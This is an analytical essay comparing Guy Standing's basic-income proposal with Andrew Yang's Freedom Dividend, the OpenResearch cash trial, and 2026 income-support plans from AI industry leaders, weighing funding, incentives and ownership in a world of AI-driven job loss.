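Economists also argue from comparative advantage that people could stay employed even if AI were better than them at everything. Computing power would be limited, so companies would use it where it was worth most and leave other tasks to people. But that work might not pay enough to live on. If an AI system can do an hour of bookkeeping for £2, no firm will pay a person much more than £2 for the same hour. Some customers would still insist on a human nursery teacher or priest, but everyone who had lost other work would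 compete for those jobs.

So if AI could do most tasks, the lump of labour reply would fail, at least as an assurance that people can go on living from wages. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks long-term income support would be necessary in that case.

Standing's recent writing is mostly about subjects other than automation. *Articles & Interviews* lists five of his pieces for 2025, on subjects such as deep-sea mining and the financing of education, and none has AI in its title. The AI pledge he signed bases its case for a dividend on collective knowledge, a reason that would apply at any level of employment. He came closest to an answer in 2019, when he told Tazzioli that there is "an infinite number of things we might genuinely want to do", such as caring for each other and for the environment. That explains how people might spend their time, but he has to rely on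 the dividend to explain what they would live on.

At about £78 a week in the first year, the dividend is too small for that. Its funding also depends more on wages than it appears to. In Demokraatti's *Tekoälymurros taisi tappaa haaveet perustulosta* (2026), Pasi Moisio, a research professor at Finland's public health institute, sees a contradiction in justifying a basic income by the disappearance of jobs and then funding it largely by taxing work. Standing's levies on rent avoid most of this problem, but £38 of the £78 would come from abolishing the personal tax allowance, which raises money only while people have taxable incomes.

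If AI moved a great deal of income from workers to owners, Standing's theory would justify raising the levies to match. But a British government would have trouble collecting them, because many of the owners would live outside Britain and hold shares in American companies.

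## How do the Freedom Dividend and the technology leaders' plans measure up?

A country can collect money from companies whose owners live elsewhere by taxing what they sell. Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur, proposed this when he ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. His Freedom Dividend would have paid $1,000 a month to every American citizen over 18, with much of the money coming from a 10% value-added tax (VAT). His campaign, Yang2020, warned in *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* that a third of American workers could lose their jobs to technology within 12 years, and that new jobs would not appear fast enough to replace those lost.

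Standing doubts that forecast, but he seems not to have published an assessment of Yang. No title from 2019 or 2020 in Standing's list *Articles & Interviews* includes Yang's name, and Standing did not mention him to Tazzioli or House of Beautiful Business. This section therefore applies Standing's criteria to the Freedom Dividend, and he might not agree with every result.

### What Yang offered

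A VAT taxes each business on the difference between what it sells and what it buys. Under a 10% VAT, if a sawmill sells wood to a carpenter for $100 and the carpenter sells a table for $300, the sawmill owes $10 and the carpenter owes $20, which together make 10% of the table's final price. Yang's campaign liked the tax because large companies are good at hiding profits but can't easily hide sales, and because "you cannot collect income tax from robots or software".

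People already on certain benefits would have had to choose between those benefits and the dividend. Scott Santens, in *There is No Policy Proposal by Any 2020 Presidential Candidate More Progressive*, a defence of the plan by a longtime basic income campaigner, sorted the main programmes:

- To get the dividend, people would give up food stamps, cash welfare for families, the food programme for mothers and young children, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a means-tested benefit mainly for disabled and older people.
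- They could keep Social Security pensions, disability insurance, unemployment insurance, housing assistance and veterans' disability payments.

The campaign wrote on its own page that disabled people would have to choose between SSI and the dividend, but a spokesman said they could have both, according to The Hill's *Universal basic income advocates warn Yang's 'Freedom Dividend' would harm low-income Americans*.

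Unlike Murray, Yang did not want to close public health programmes. In *Interview with Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang*, he told Murphy he was "all for single-payer health care", in which the state insures everyone, though he thought cash would be easier to deliver first.

The Freedom Dividend meets most of Standing's definition, but it excludes children, whom Standing would pay, and all noncitizen immigrants, some of whom he might pay. Under Yang's plan, a nurse with a green card would pay the VAT but get no dividend.

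### Who would gain

The dividend would have been worth much less to people who had to give up benefits for it. Suppose shops pass the whole VAT on to their customers. Each recipient's monthly gain is then $1,000, minus the benefits they give up, minus a tenth of what they spend on taxed goods. Groceries and clothing don't count, because Yang exempted them. Here are three invented cases:

| Person | Benefits given up | Taxed spending | Extra tax | Monthly change |
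|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from benefits to the dividend | $800 | $1,800 | $180 | +$20 |
| Takes the dividend and had no benefits | $0 | $5,000 | $500 | +$500 |
| Keeps benefits and gets no dividend | $0 | $900 | $90 | −$90 |

The person who spends $5,000 a month gains 25 times as much as the person who was on benefits. The campaign expected businesses to absorb some of the tax. If they absorbed half, the person who was on benefits would gain $110 and the person spending $5,000 would gain $750. But economic studies largely agree that the final customer pays most of a VAT, according to The Week's *Andrew Yang's UBI problem*.

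Some American supporters of basic income opposed the plan for this reason. Jim Pugh, co-director of the Universal Income Project, told The Hill that making people choose "would keep many struggling people in the same place". Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, went further and said that nobody who gave up public assistance for the dividend would be better off. Reich's claim is too strong, as an example from Santens shows. Anna, a single mother, receives $583 a month in cash welfare and food stamps. She would gain $417 a month by switching, and about $317 even if she spent all $1,000 on taxed goods.

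Critics also called the VAT regressive, because poorer people spend more of their income. Santens replied that the tax and the payment should be judged together. If someone gives a homeless man $100 and asks for $10 back, the man is still $90 better off. Santens cited a UBI Center analysis that found 86% of people would gain overall. The poorest tenth would have almost 120% more disposable income, and the richest tenth would have 4% less.

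Much of these average gains would go to people who currently get nothing. Santens counts 13 million Americans in poverty who receive no federal help, and the dividend would reach the citizens among them without an application that could be rejected. But the person in the third row of the table would not share in these gains. Santens acknowledged that people who kept their benefits could lose up to 10% of their spending power, and said Yang had suggested raising those benefits to compensate.

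Santens uses another example to argue against letting everyone keep their benefits on top of the dividend. Tom receives $750 a month in benefits, which he would lose if he took a job paying $2,000, so today the job would raise his income by $1,250. If he had swapped his benefits for the dividend, the job would raise his income by the full $2,000, from $1,000 to $3,000. If he had both, the job would again raise it by only $1,250, from $1,750 to $3,000.

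Santens is right that keeping the old benefits would keep their penalty on work. But replacing them increases Tom's incentive to work only by giving him $750 less while he is out of work than he would get with both payments. Once he has the job, his income is $3,000 either way.

Standing also wants to phase out means-tested benefits, as long as nobody ends up worse off. The Freedom Dividend meets that condition for Tom, who even unemployed would have more than he does now. It doesn't meet it for the person who keeps her benefits unless the government raises them, so for Standing the compensation Yang suggested would have to be a firm part of the plan.

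### A dividend from whose property?

Yang sometimes described the payment much as Standing would. Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018) summarised his view that it was a dividend for the people as "the owners of this country". His campaign page also mentions Thomas Paine's idea of a "natural inheritance".

A shareholder's dividend comes from a company the shareholder partly owns, but the Freedom Dividend would have come mostly from taxes, many of them paid by the people who received it. The public would not have acquired any shares, land or patents. A VAT also does not tax profits that owners reinvest instead of spending, and in Standing's account of rentier capitalism those are a large part of what the rich accumulate.

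Standing's own carbon levy is regressive, so he could not object to the VAT merely because it is regressive too. In *From rentier capitalism to pandemic slump*, a 2020 University of Sydney discussion, he said carbon taxes would be acceptable only if the revenue went back to people as part of a basic income. Santens defends the VAT in the same way.

A carbon levy charges people for using up an atmosphere that belongs to everyone, whereas a VAT on a haircut takes money from the barber or the customer, neither of whom has taken anything from the commons. They could fairly complain that their work was paying for somebody else's idleness, which is the objection Standing's levies on rent are supposed to avoid. Standing (2024) also argued in *A US Basic Income Experiment that Wasn't* that countries can afford a basic income without raising income or consumption taxes.

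Yang's budget also had problems. Paying 250 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3 trillion a year. The campaign expected the VAT to raise $800 billion, but the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, estimated it would raise about $600 billion, a fifth of the total cost.

The campaign also counted on $800–900 billion in revenue from faster economic growth, citing a forecast by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Yang told Murphy that this forecast assumed the government would borrow the money, and that the institute expected a smaller effect if taxes funded the scheme. He was confident that moving money to people who would spend it would still produce growth. He may be right, but that doesn't justify using a forecast based on borrowing for a plan that relied on taxes.

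### The OpenResearch trial

Yang's campaign told voters that cash payments reduce working hours only among new mothers and young people in school. The research group OpenResearch later tested the amount Yang had proposed, in a trial backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, according to *On the UBI Paper*, a blog post about the results.

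The researchers published their findings in July 2024. According to Standing's summary, recipients were working 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group by the end of the trial. The gap was 1.8 hours for people in their twenties, and the effect was not statistically significant for people who had not been single parents at the start. Recipients were more likely to look for and apply for jobs. In the final year they were also 14% more likely to be in education or training, and those with the lowest starting incomes were 34% more likely.

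Black recipients were nine percentage points more likely than Black members of the comparison group to have started or helped start a business. For women, the difference was five points. Recipients visited doctors and dentists more often, and men were much less likely to drink excessively. But Chris Giles of the *Financial Times*, whose hostile column provoked Standing's reply, pointed out that surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health, and that mental health improved only in the first year.

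Standing had taken part in early discussions of the project at Stanford, and he sympathised with the researchers' difficulties. But he insisted that they had not tested a basic income:

- Only people aged 21 to 40 could join, and only if their household income was below three times the federal poverty line.
- Just one person in each household received money. Someone who lived alone had $1,000 to herself, while a recipient in a family of four might in effect have had $250.
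- The trial excluded people in subsidised housing and households where anyone received disability benefits.
- Recipients made up much less than 1% of the population of their counties.
- Some recipients could lose means-tested benefits if their income rose. The researchers tried to prevent this but could not protect every major programme in Texas.

The American trial's main weakness is that it scattered 1,000 recipients across 19 counties, so they made up a small share of each county's population. In one of Standing's Indian pilots, everyone in nine communities received a basic income and nobody in 13 others did. That design can show whether local shops gain customers or whether neighbours lend to each other more cheaply, effects that the American trial can't detect. Standing also complained that the American trial left out the taxes that would pay for a national scheme, but the villagers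 in his pilot didn't pay for their basic income either.

Some of his other objections are weaker. He pointed out that 87% of the participants were volunteers and that the researchers recruited extra people from minority groups. Both facts make it harder to apply the results to all Americans, but they don't explain a difference between recipients and the comparison group, because participants were assigned to the groups at random.

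Standing also stressed, against Giles, that recipients' employment went up. The comparison group's did too, and the effect of the money is the difference between the groups. Standing says recipients started with slightly lower employment, in which case the useful figure is how much each group gained, but he doesn't give it. He suggests that recipients may have spent the missing 1.3 hours a week filling in the researchers' time diaries, although the comparison group presumably had diaries too.

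Standing is more convincing about how to interpret the drop in hours. The researchers did not count unpaid care as work, so people may have spent some of the hours they cut from paid work on care. A 23-year-old who works fewer hours while she trains as an electrician may well work and earn more later.

Standing also treats good and bad results differently. He calls the results "almost irrelevant" for judging a basic income, yet he welcomes the gains in education and says the findings on business match those from India. If the design differed too much from a basic income for the bad results to count, the good ones shouldn't count either. He concludes that pilots are better at showing how a policy works than whether it is right. Since his case for a basic income is mainly ethical, no trial could change his mind about the principle.

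### The plans of 2026

In a May 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, Knight reports, Altman said he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own. He now favours public wealth funds that would give citizens a stake in AI companies' gains, or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for everyone.

Elon Musk expects AI and robots to make work optional within 10 to 20 years and to end poverty, with a "universal high income". *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) describes this income as a government payment. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, Dario Amodei would fund income support by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. Economists at Google DeepMind prefer a negative income tax.

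| Plan | Who would own the assets | Who could claim a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Standing's social dividend | A commons fund would hold some of them | Every legal resident, after a waiting period for migrants |
| Yang's Freedom Dividend | Present owners | Every adult citizen |
| Altman's public wealth funds | The public would hold a share | Citizens, as part-owners |
| Musk's universal high income | Present owners | Everyone, once machines produce enough |
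| Amodei's income support | Present owners, who would pay more tax | People it covers, if job losses are large and permanent |
| Negative income tax | Present owners | Anyone whose income is below the threshold |

Altman's wealth funds are the closest of these plans to Standing's commons fund, but a fund that paid out 4% a year would need $75 trillion to give 250 million adults $1,000 a month. If the public instead owned a tenth of AI companies worth $10 trillion in total, the same payout rate would give each adult about $13 a month.

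If the government bought the public's stake in companies at the market price, taxpayers would be paying for something that Standing thinks already belongs partly to them. He would have companies hand over part of their income because they profit from common wealth. Universal basic compute is further from his definition of basic income, which requires cash or a close substitute. People with no use for computing power would have to sell their share, and it would fetch less as computing became cheaper.

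Under Musk's and Amodei's plans, the companies would remain privately owned and the government would redistribute some of the proceeds. In 2020 Standing told House of Beautiful Business that technology platforms were like "big landlords", which collect rent and also profit from their users' unpaid work. A tax would take some of that rent without changing who owns the platforms. If a handful of companies supplied most of the money for everyone's income, a government might also hesitate to regulate them, and republican freedom is meant to rule out that kind of dependence.

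Amodei's plan also depends on a forecast coming true, and governments might argue for years about whether job losses were permanent. In the meantime, he wants governments to encourage employers to avoid layoffs and to provide wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid jobs, according to Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*. Standing's dividend would pay a manager and a cleaner the same amount, but wage insurance would pay more to whoever lost more income. If it covered half of any drop in pay, a manager whose pay fell from $9,000 a month to $5,000 would get $2,000, while a cleaner whose pay fell from $2,400 to $2,000 would get $200.

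He would probably dislike the incentives to prevent layoffs too. When the British government subsidised wages during the pandemic to keep people in their jobs, he published an article called "The job retention scheme makes no sense, basic income does".

Musk predicts that people will receive an income but does not propose giving them a right to it. If machines made everything cheap and governments shared out the proceeds, people might well receive far more than Standing would pay them. But they would have no claim to the money if the abundance came late or the government chose not to share it. A negative income tax can create a legal right to a payment, but the payment shrinks as a person earns more.

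Standing has kept to the language of rights. His *Recent Publications* list includes "Basic income as a right to shared wealth", an article in *The Humanist Review of AI* from 18 November 2026. Yang has moved in the same direction, at least on paper. He and Standing both signed *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, which calls for a permanent, unconditional income floor.

The pledge also argues for a dividend on the grounds that companies trained AI on everyone's labour, including "every word written" and every song composed. By that reasoning, a novelist might deserve more than someone who has never published a sentence, and only the argument from inherited knowledge gives them equal shares.

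Public services get little attention in these plans. In the remarks Knight quotes, Altman, Musk and Amodei neither promise to keep them nor propose to close them. Knight also quotes Reich, who suggests using wealth taxes to pay for child care, elder care and health care.

In the University of Sydney discussion, an audience member worried that governments would use a basic income as an excuse to privatise health and education. Standing answered that they had been privatising services for years without one, and added that "you can't win a game of golf with only one club". Even a family with a universal high income of $5,000 a month for each adult could not pay for a child's $400,000 treatment, so a government that offered such an income would also have to decide who insured the family.
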